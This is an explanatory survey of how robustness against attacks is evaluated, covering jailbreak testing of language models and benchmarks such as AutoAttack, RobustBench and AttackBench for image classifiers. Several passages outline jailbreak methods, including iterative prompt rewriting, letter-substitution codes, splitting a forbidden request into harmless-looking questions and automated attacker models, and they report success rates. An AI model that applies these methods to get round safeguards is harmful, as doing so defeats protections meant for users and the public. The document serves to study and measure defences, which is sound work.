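Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem is more fundamental than weak testing. They say robustness is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than it was for image classifiers, where a decade of work had already produced little lasting progress.

The first difficulty is defining a successful attack, and the other difficulties follow from it. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image makes the model label it wrongly. "Harmful" text has no such definition, and the attacker may type anything. Limits on pixel changes gave researchers the same bounded problem, but Rando and colleagues see no equivalent for jailbreaks. Without a bounded set of attacks, it is unclear what two defences should have in common before anyone compares them.

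Searching for attacks is harder too. Text is discrete, the aim is vague, and expert humans still find worse failures than algorithms do. Designers therefore cannot easily train against strong attacks or rule them out in testing. In evaluation, the judge's errors can favour a particular defence. For example, a defence that filters outputs using a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without notice, so later researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

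They consider several replies. One is that problems have become harder simply because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They largely agree, but think research aimed at scientific understanding still needs narrow, formal problems on which progress would be visible. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks, because some outputs are unacceptable in any context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it difficult even to state what a model must never produce. A third is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept this, but see real improvement only in average security and very little in worst-case security.

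Their title says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. If evaluations cannot measure worst-case robustness, they also cannot show that it hasn't improved. The argument does explain why the 2025 re-test could break defences so convincingly and still not rank them. One working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but ranking defences requires an agreed set of attacks, which language-model researchers don't have.

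Some work from 2026 sets the missing limits by assumption. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lets the attacker control only the user's prompt, for a single turn, with no access to the model's internals. It gives all techniques of the same kind an equal number of queries when choosing representative attacks, and each chosen attack keeps that number in the tests of defences. Scores gathered this way are much easier to compare, but they don't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who carries on a conversation.

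Single-turn tests can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find over a longer conversation. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an AI agent over several rounds, changing its approach in response to the agent's replies. When they kept everything else the same and counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak* (2026) likewise tests its defence with a second language model that revises each prompt after reading the reply. Such an attacker needs no access to the target's internals, and other researchers can run the same one against their own defences. However, its attacks are limited by how well the attacking model can adapt, so these tests don't show how much a skilled person would add.

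## One fixed set of attacks as a shared yardstick: AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020, researchers began ranking defences for image classifiers without tailoring an attack to each one. They test every model with one strong set of attacks, AutoAttack, at the same settings, and a public leaderboard called RobustBench ranks the results. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

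### The four attacks

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) aimed for a test that did not depend on the evaluator's skill. Even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could overestimate robustness, which Croce and Hein attributed to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each defence.

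They began with PGD, the standard gradient search. Its results depend heavily on the step size, which users normally choose once and keep. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the pixel limit ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The search therefore covers a wide area first and then refines its best result.

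PGD can also fail because its usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the scale of the model's scores. A classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Suppose the top three scores are 10, 8 and 5, and the first label is correct. That label gets a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is usable. If the designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the model makes the same decisions, but the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The scaling masks the model's gradients without making it more robust.

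Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(correct label's score − best wrong label's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, this is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the model is wrong.

AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
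2. APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims for a specific wrong label. It tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label and succeeds if that change is within the limit. It also tries nine labels.
4. Square Attack, a random search that sees only the model's scores and may make 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

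Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

### Why the combined score is lower

This is the per-input worst case, applied to a fixed set of attacks. Suppose a model labels ten images correctly when nobody attacks it, and the four attacks, each run on all ten, have these results:

| Attack | Images fooled | Accuracy under this attack alone |
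|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| FAB | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 50% |
| Square Attack | 7 | 90% |
| At least one of the four | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The combined score can't be higher than the lowest single score, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on an image that the best attack missed. Square Attack is the weakest here by a wide margin, but it lowers the combined score by 10 points.

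Croce and Hein's results include a real case of this. One CIFAR-10 model from 2019 scored 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% under the four attacks, in the order listed above, and 26.93% under all of them together. Its designers had reported 66.9%. An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have thought the reported figure was right.

Any of the four attacks can fail badly. Another model kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD and 0% under the targeted version. The targeted version was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model.

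### Published defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. The remaining model's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported. Its designers had tested it with an attack that restarted PGD 180 times and needed much more computation than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences by averaging gradients over 20 runs. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine of these tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

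AutoAttack also changed the ranking. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the one with the highest published robust accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The original adversarially trained model from 2018 fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein found that several other defences that had claimed record robustness also did worse than this older model.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. That seems about right, given how many published robustness figures it showed to be too high.

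### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a permanent leaderboard, with separate rankings for different datasets and threat models. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs, but in 100 classes), an attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and for ImageNet the limit is 4/255. Another CIFAR-10 ranking limits the overall size of the change instead. Other rankings cover common corruptions such as blur, which involve no attacker, and their score is an average.

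A new entry needs a public paper, and its designers must share the trained model so that the maintainers can run the test themselves. Designers who do not share it may get a temporary entry marked "unverified". The rules exclude three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero. Testing these properly takes a gradient approximation made for the particular defence.
- Randomised models. Their answer to the same image can vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
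- Models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, which makes gradients very difficult or expensive to compute.

Croce and colleagues argue that most such defences obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness. (The project's current description makes an exception for those with provable guarantees.) They acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but would rather have reliable scores for fewer models than open it to everyone and risk drastically overestimating robustness.

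AutoAttack sometimes misses many adversarial examples, even for eligible models. The leaderboard therefore shows a "best known" accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. They regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, since adaptive attacks are slow and by definition can't be standardised.

The software also warns users when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, a familiar sign of masked gradients. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All prompted this warning. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy, AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.40%.

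### The leading scores

An adversarially trained model from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* ranks first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. It labels 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. MeanSparse, also from 2024, ranks second, with a higher AutoAttack score (75.28%) but a lower best known accuracy (73.10%). The CIFAR-100 leader, from 2023, has an accuracy of 42.67% under AutoAttack and a best known accuracy of 42.66%.

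No model from 2025 or 2026 has entered the main CIFAR-10 ranking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of the leaderboard, dates its 98 defended models from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) names the same two leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Defences may still be improving, since the leaderboard only includes models that people submit.

Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model based only on the AutoAttack column of the RobustBench table. RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, so its top model is different.

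### What the ranking supports

The leaderboard is good at screening out weak defences. Four defended models on the CIFAR-10 table keep less than 2% accuracy, including one whose designers had reported 32.32%. A designer can now find a failure like this before publishing, without inventing an attack.

It also gives a consistent record of progress. The original adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%. Later leaders score 59.53% (2019), 65.88% (2020), 70.69% (2023) and 73.71% (2024). All these models were tested with the same attacks, so the rise is a real improvement against those attacks.

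Scores are comparable only if everyone runs the test unchanged. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one model's accuracy as 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A reader who compared the first number with another model's AutoAttack score would overestimate the first model's relative robustness by nearly 9 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a reduced version of AutoAttack, with three of the attacks, 40 steps instead of 100 and a quarter of the test images. That is a reasonable way to save computing power, but the results are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

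A higher rank doesn't always mean a better training method either. The current CIFAR-10 leader is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Comparing the ninth and tenth models is a fairer test of method, because they use the same architecture and 20 million synthetic images each. They score 67.73% and 67.31%, a difference of 42 images in 10,000.

Stronger attacks have so far barely lowered these scores for most adversarially trained models. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. It can change the loss, remove or approximate parts of the model that hinder the attack, and run several attacks in sequence. On five leading RobustBench models of the time, its results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.08 points, and the models' ranking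 stayed the same.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) automates the choice of the fixed set. Its method, AutoAE, starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that succeeds on the most additional images per step of computation. If one candidate would succeed on 30 new images in 100 steps and another on 20 in 50 steps, AutoAE picks the second, then reassesses all the candidates on the remaining images. Later additions tend to gain less because fewer images are left. The paper uses this property to prove that the finished set succeeds at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as often as the best possible set built from the same candidates with the same number of steps. The guarantee applies to the defence used to build the set and does not cover attacks outside the candidate pool.

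They built one set of attacks for each of two kinds of limit on the change, using older models (the one for per-pixel limits ranked only 49th), and ran both sets unchanged on 45 leading defences. In 29 cases the attacks pushed accuracy below the best known figure, but mostly by a few hundredths of a percentage point. For example, one model's accuracy fell from 60.41% to 60.32%. RobustBench still lists 60.41% as that model's best known accuracy, so even this column can be slightly out of date.

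These small differences suggest that AutoAttack comes close to the real limit for such models, although the new sets use much the same kinds of search and could miss the same adversarial examples. A model trained so that its robustness can be proved provides better evidence. It is provably robust on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, so AutoAttack is wrong by at most 0.4 points for this model. Few models have a proven accuracy that close to their AutoAttack score, and the leader's 73.71% is only an upper limit.

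The ranking also leaves out how much accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images. Bunzel calculates that the 98 CIFAR-10 models are on average 12 points less accurate on these images than the best undefended classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

### Defences that AutoAttack overrates

AutoAttack is much less reliable for defences that do something other than improve adversarial training. Yao and colleagues tested 24 defences, and for ten of them their program found attacks that reduced accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was for a defence that rejects suspicious images. Its accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, well above the five leading RobustBench models in the same study, but only 26.87% under a sequence of eight attacks that the program assembled.

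In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. In 2021, Yao and colleagues automated part of the work with a program that recombines known techniques, but they still considered truly new attacks beyond such tools. In one test, they removed a technique known to reduce a defence's accuracy under attack to 0.16%, and the program found another attack that reduced it to 2.31%. The program reduced another defence's accuracy to 3.07%, while a hand-made attack had reduced it to 0%.

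A more recent defence, called "ensemble everything everywhere", makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its designers used AutoAttack results as evidence of its robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the designers' code and measured 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then attacked it in stages, using 100 test images:

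| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Also: compute the attack on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% |
| Also: average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Also: more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Combining this with a second tailored attack lowered the figure to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. None of the techniques was new. The unusual rule for combining predictions had masked the gradients, and replacing it with a plain average during the search was enough to get round the masking.

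RobustBench would have excluded this defence for being randomised, so the case supports its entry rules. The case also shows that tailored attacks can contain bugs. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found one in the first version of the report that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. A tailored attack is new code that few people have checked, whereas hundreds of researchers have used AutoAttack.

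### Designing to a fixed test

The entry rules don't catch every problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in models that are fully differentiable and have none of the components that usually cause it. Four RobustBench entries add a component to a model that is also on the leaderboard, so readers can see what the addition achieved. Three use MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in the network's internal signals. The fourth adds a neural ODE block, a layer based on a differential equation.

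| Original model and addition | Original, best known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Fourth-placed CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Eleventh-placed CIFAR-10 model, neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, every addition seemed to improve robustness, by between 1 and 5 points. Further attacks then brought each result below the original model's. For MeanSparse, the further attack was APGD with an approximate gradient for the added component. For the neural ODE, reusing adversarial images computed on the original model was enough. All these figures are upper limits on robustness, so they don't prove that the additions did harm, but there is no longer any evidence here that they helped.

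A fixed public test makes this kind of error more likely over time. Designers can run AutoAttack on many versions of a defence and publish the one that scores best. Some versions will score well only because they happen to obstruct these four attacks, so choosing by score favours them too, even if nobody intends to game the test. RobustBench's maintainers invite adaptive attacks partly because of this risk, which they call "overadaptation". The invitation only helps for models that somebody attacks. The best known figure equals the AutoAttack figure for 82 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, and the table does not show how many of those 82 anyone has seriously tried to break by other means.

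Some researchers also criticise the choice of threat model. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a simple detector would in practice stop nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at the 8/255 limit. It also finds that the attacks become less effective on higher-resolution images. The detection argument is weakened because an attacker who knows about a detector can search for images that get past it, as Uesato and colleagues did. But Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment, since small pixel changes and common corruptions may not represent the threats a model will face.

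## Ranking attacks when a success is known to exist

When a strong set of attacks such as AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, either the model is robust or the attacks missed one. An evaluator can rule out the first explanation by testing attacks on a problem known to have a solution. Any failure is then due to the attack, so the evaluator can rank attacks by how often they succeed. The evaluator may have planted the solution in the model, found it by brute force, or taken it from another attack.

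### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify a defended image classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example. They leave most of the network alone, because it may contain whatever obstructs the attack, and replace only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each label. For each image, they take these steps:

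1. Draw random images well inside the limit ε on changes, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Run both groups through the defended network up to its last layer and record the features.
3. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and those near it, and another label to the images at the limit. If the layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly, leave this image out of the test.
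4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old layer's, since very large or small scores can defeat a weak attack.
5. Run the defence's original attack on this two-label classifier.

Every image at the limit is an allowed modification of the original and receives a different label, so a sufficiently strong attack should succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and passing requires at least 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If these succeed almost as often as the attack, passing is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

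Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in one version and a planted example that it flags in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the first version if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified problem, but it is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Researchers had already broken nine of the corresponding defences. Nobody had broken the other two, and in both cases the low test score led to the discovery of a real fault. For one, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of attack steps from 20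 to 75 raised that rate to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence's reported accuracy was 99% against an attack that ignored its detector. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced this to below 12%.

For seven of the eleven defences, a stronger attack that broke the defence also passed the test. For the other four, the stronger attack broke the defence but scored below 0.95. A low score doesn't invalidate an attack's successes, but it suggests that some of the images on which the attack failed are also vulnerable, and that the model's true accuracy is therefore even lower than measured.

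Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not detect this error because the modified classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

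Zimmermann and colleagues therefore call passing the test a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good evaluation. Real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. They may also be easier to find, since the tester can make the planted examples harder to find by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to them. On one defence, doing so lowered the scores of two attacks that had left the real model with 32.32% and 8.16% accuracy, while FAB, which had left it with 0.71%, kept a perfect score. In that case, the attack that did best on the planted examples was also the best on the real model.

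Every attack that a tester tries can also miss planted examples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to contain counterexamples at known positions and reports how well strong attacks found them. In 22 of 26 networks, at least seven counterexamples were not found by any attack, mostly because they lay very close to the decision boundary. The benchmark tests verifiers, programs that try to prove that no allowed change alters a network's output. In the version that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes, every problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

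### Finding out why an attack failed

A low score on a planted test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides six automatic checks for failures in gradient attacks, each with a suggested fix.

| What the check detects | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it. | Replace the step that blocks it with a smooth approximation. |
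| The loss jumps around when the image changes very slightly. | Average over many small random changes. |
| The search found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one. | Return the best image found. |
| The loss was still falling when the search stopped. | Use more steps or a different step size. |
| The result fools a substitute model but not the defended one. | Attack the complete defence. |
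| The search fails even with no limit on changes. | Change the loss. |

The third fault is a programming mistake that makes an attack discard adversarial examples it has already found. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. It affected 23% of images in the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that had set off AutoAttack's warning about masked gradients. The loss in that test was also unstable, and some searches stopped too early. Fixing these problems reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from 67% to 9%. The original test of another defence used only ten steps of PGD, and using 100 reduced its accuracy from 48% to zero.

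The checks found no problems in the evaluation of an adversarially trained model, which kept 48% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues point out that a more powerful attack may still do better even when an evaluation passes every check.

### Brute-forced test cases for language models

The number of short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) is finite, so an evaluator can find a working attack on a small language model by trying a great many of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* to interpret a result that looked reassuring. They had run two optimisation attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. With up to 30 tokens, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

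To learn whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2, an older model with no such training. They put short sequences in front of a piece of Wikipedia text, trying every possible sequence or a million random ones if there were too many, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. Some texts nearly always lead to the same next token. "Barack" usually leads to "Obama", but if the words before it are "The first name [", the model will probably produce a closing bracket. In each test case, the attack must make GPT-2 produce a rare output of this kind, with a probability of about one in a million. The brute-force search has already found a sequence that does this, so a solution is known to exist.

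| Tokens available to the attack | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the brute-force search used | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of such attacks was no evidence that chatbots were robust. They conjectured that a better text attack would make aligned models produce harmful output, partly because image attacks had succeeded every time on models that accept images.

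The test cases were probably harder than the task they represented. ARCA had made GPT-2 produce toxic text up to 84% of the time, but it solved only 11.1% of the test cases. The 11.1% is therefore not an estimate of the share of Vicuna's weaknesses that ARCA would find. The results still show that these attacks often fail when a success exists, which was enough to undermine the reassuring result.

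### Automated attacks since 2023

These success rates are now of historical interest. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appeared later in 2023, confirmed the conjecture by making optimisation attacks work on aligned chatbots. Researchers have since begun to automate inventing such attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts with more than 30 existing attacks, then repeatedly designs, programs and tests new ones. The agent looks for the algorithm that makes a chosen reply most probable under the target model.

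OpenAI's GPT-Red is a language model trained to attack other models. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it based on the result, without needing the target's parameters. During training, the defending models were learning to resist it, so it had to keep finding new methods. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, where it found more working attacks than human participants had. It also found attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It no longer holds in general that skilled people find worse failures than algorithms, though this was a reasonable view when Nasr and colleagues ran their contest.

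Even so, outperforming people doesn't show how many working attacks GPT-Red missed. Measuring that would require test cases with known solutions, and finding those by brute force already took so much compute in 2023 that Carlini and colleagues did it only on GPT-2. Evaluators therefore often settle for an easier reference point, the best result that any known attack has achieved.

### AttackBench and the best known result

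In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) use this reference point to rank gradient attacks on image classifiers. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and some of them on four ImageNet models. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest change with which each attack fooled the model. The smallest across all attacks is the best known result for that image. Together, these results show how a hypothetical attack would perform if it always used the best tested method for each image.

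To score a real attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner, leaving less area under it. Let ρ be the model's accuracy with no attack, and ε₀ the smallest limit at which the imaginary attack fools the model on every image. If A is the area under the real attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and B the area under the imaginary attack's curve, then

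local optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − B)

The score is 1 if the attack matches the best known result on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial examples up to ε₀. Averaging the score over several models gives the attack's global optimality.

Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and attacks P and Q need the changes shown below to fool it. A researcher later adds attack R.

| Image | P | Q | Best known | R | Best known after R |
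|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Local optimality of P and Q before R | 0.50 | 0.83 | | | |
| Local optimality after R | 0.33 | 0 | | 0.67 | |

In this example, each area is the average of the changes, counting anything above ε₀ as ε₀. Before R is added, ε₀ is 4 and B is 2.5. P's area is 3.25, so its score is (4 − 3.25)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.50. Adding R lowers ε₀ to 2. Q never succeeds with a change smaller than 2, so Q's score falls to zero. P now ranks above Q, although neither attack has changed. Cinà and colleagues compare 102 implementations, so one more is unlikely to change the scores this much, but they recalculate the scores whenever somebody adds an attack.

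No attack in the study reached a global optimality of 100%. The highest score on CIFAR-10 with a limit on the change per pixel was 97.6%, for the targeted version of APGD that AutoAttack uses. Even the best attack therefore missed some smaller changes that other attacks found, which supports combining attacks.

The same attack could also score very differently depending on its implementation. With a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its creators' code and about 26% in the public library ART. The library's version starts the search five times instead of once, so it used up its queries before trying smaller changes. An evaluator who relied on that version under the same budget would have greatly overestimated the models' robustness. The ranking therefore applies to programs with particular settings and budgets, and it may not carry over to other versions of the same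 attacks.

### Combining the variants of one jailbreak

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, apply the same idea to the settings of a single jailbreak. Papers often report the ASR of only a few settings, or only the best. Maple and colleagues add union coverage, the share of harmful requests on which at least one tested setting succeeded. They examined PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter-substitution code and sends the request in that code.

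| Attack and target | Settings tested | ASR of the best setting | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |

The best setting's ASR was 18 to 33 percentage points below union coverage, so a defender who looked only at that setting would have missed many vulnerable requests. Maple and colleagues accept that the best setting's ASR is meaningful, but argue that a real attacker can try several settings. This seems right for estimating risk, and AutoAttack combines its four attacks in the same way.

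It is less clear whether Maple and colleagues are right that the settings suit different requests. Union coverage gives the attacker 9 or 36 tries per request, while the best setting gets one. Repeating the best setting would probably have closed some of the gap, and every extra try also gives the judge another chance to count a harmless answer as a success. With one round of rewriting on Mistral-7B, PAIR's three prompt templates succeeded on 24%, 19% and 17% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on 49% of requests, close to the observed 48%. Templates that suit different requests could produce this result, but so could chance variation between tries. A fairer test would give the best template three tries as well.

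On all three models, the best setting for the bijection attack left all 26 letters unchanged, so the "code" was plain text. Mistral-7B's 81% may therefore reflect how rarely that model refuses a plain request more than the strength of the attack.

### Beating every fixed attack

A new jailbreak can succeed more often on average than any older one and still do worse than the older ones combined. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, compared their own adaptive attack with nine fixed ways of rewriting a request, using 100 harmful requests and Google's Gemma 4. To estimate the probability that the model would try to comply, they forced its response to start with each of the 100 most likely first tokens, sampled 100 continuations of each, and weighted the results by each first token's probability. Their attack averaged 0.79, and the best fixed attack averaged 0.63.

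Zhou and Wang nevertheless warn that beating every fixed attack would not show that a method is better than a "per-behavior oracle envelope", an attacker with no limit on effort, or attacks on requests outside the test. The envelope takes the highest score that any of the nine fixed attacks achieved on each request. It is an oracle because it uses the results of all nine attacks to choose which one to count.

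Their figures show that the first warning was needed. The envelope averaged 0.88 and the new attack 0.79. An attacker who had to choose one method for all 100 requests should choose the new one, but someone who could try all nine old ones and recognise a success would do better. The envelope is the best of only nine attacks, so it is not an upper bound on what an unlimited attacker could achieve.

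The best attack for a request can also change when the model gains a defence. Zhou and Wang simulated a defence that steers the model away from first tokens that tend to lead to harmful answers. On Gemma 3, the average risk with the defence in place was 0.57 when they picked the strongest of the nine attacks for each request based on results without the defence, and 0.87 when they took the defence into account. An evaluator who reuses the best known attacks from an undefended model may therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is, even against attacks already in the collection.

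## Scoring a defence against one that knew the attack: ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench

AttackBench scores an attack against the best result any known attack has achieved. Two benchmarks for image classifiers score defences similarly, dividing a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a model trained on that attack. The tested model should not have been trained on the attack, so the score indicates how well its robustness carries over to attacks its designers did not foresee.

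### The UAR score

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced the first of these benchmarks, ImageNet-UA. Kang was the first author of the original version, and Kaufmann of a 2023 revision that changed the scoring. The original uses a score called UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness). For an attack A and a model M,

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

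Acc(A, ε, M) is model M's accuracy when attack A may distort each image by up to ε. ATA(A, ε), the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy against A at that ε among models trained on A. Each attack has its own six values of ε.

The example below uses the Elastic attack, which warps an image by smoothly shifting its pixels. The ATA figures are the real ones for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but the tested model is invented.

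| Distortion size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the attack (ATA) | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% | 402.3 |
| Tested model | 80% | 70% | 45% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 221 |

The tested model's UAR is 100 × 221 / 402.3, or 54.9.

The divisor in this fraction comes from models trained on examples of the attack, whereas the tested model's designers are meant to have worked without knowledge of it. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the original paper, explains that a score near 100 implies performance comparable to that of a defence with prior knowledge of the attack. Such a score is hard to reach because the divisor takes the best accuracy separately at each of six sizes, and no single model was best at all of them. Even three models trained on Elastic itself scored only 68, 81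 and 91 against it.

OpenAI warns that testing too narrow a range of distortion sizes can reverse the conclusions. It recommends going up to the largest distortion at which people can still recognise the images, and using adversarially trained models to set the range. Against a weak model, an attack succeeds with a small change, so the images look only slightly distorted even when the limit is far too high.

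### Better on the known attack, worse on the others

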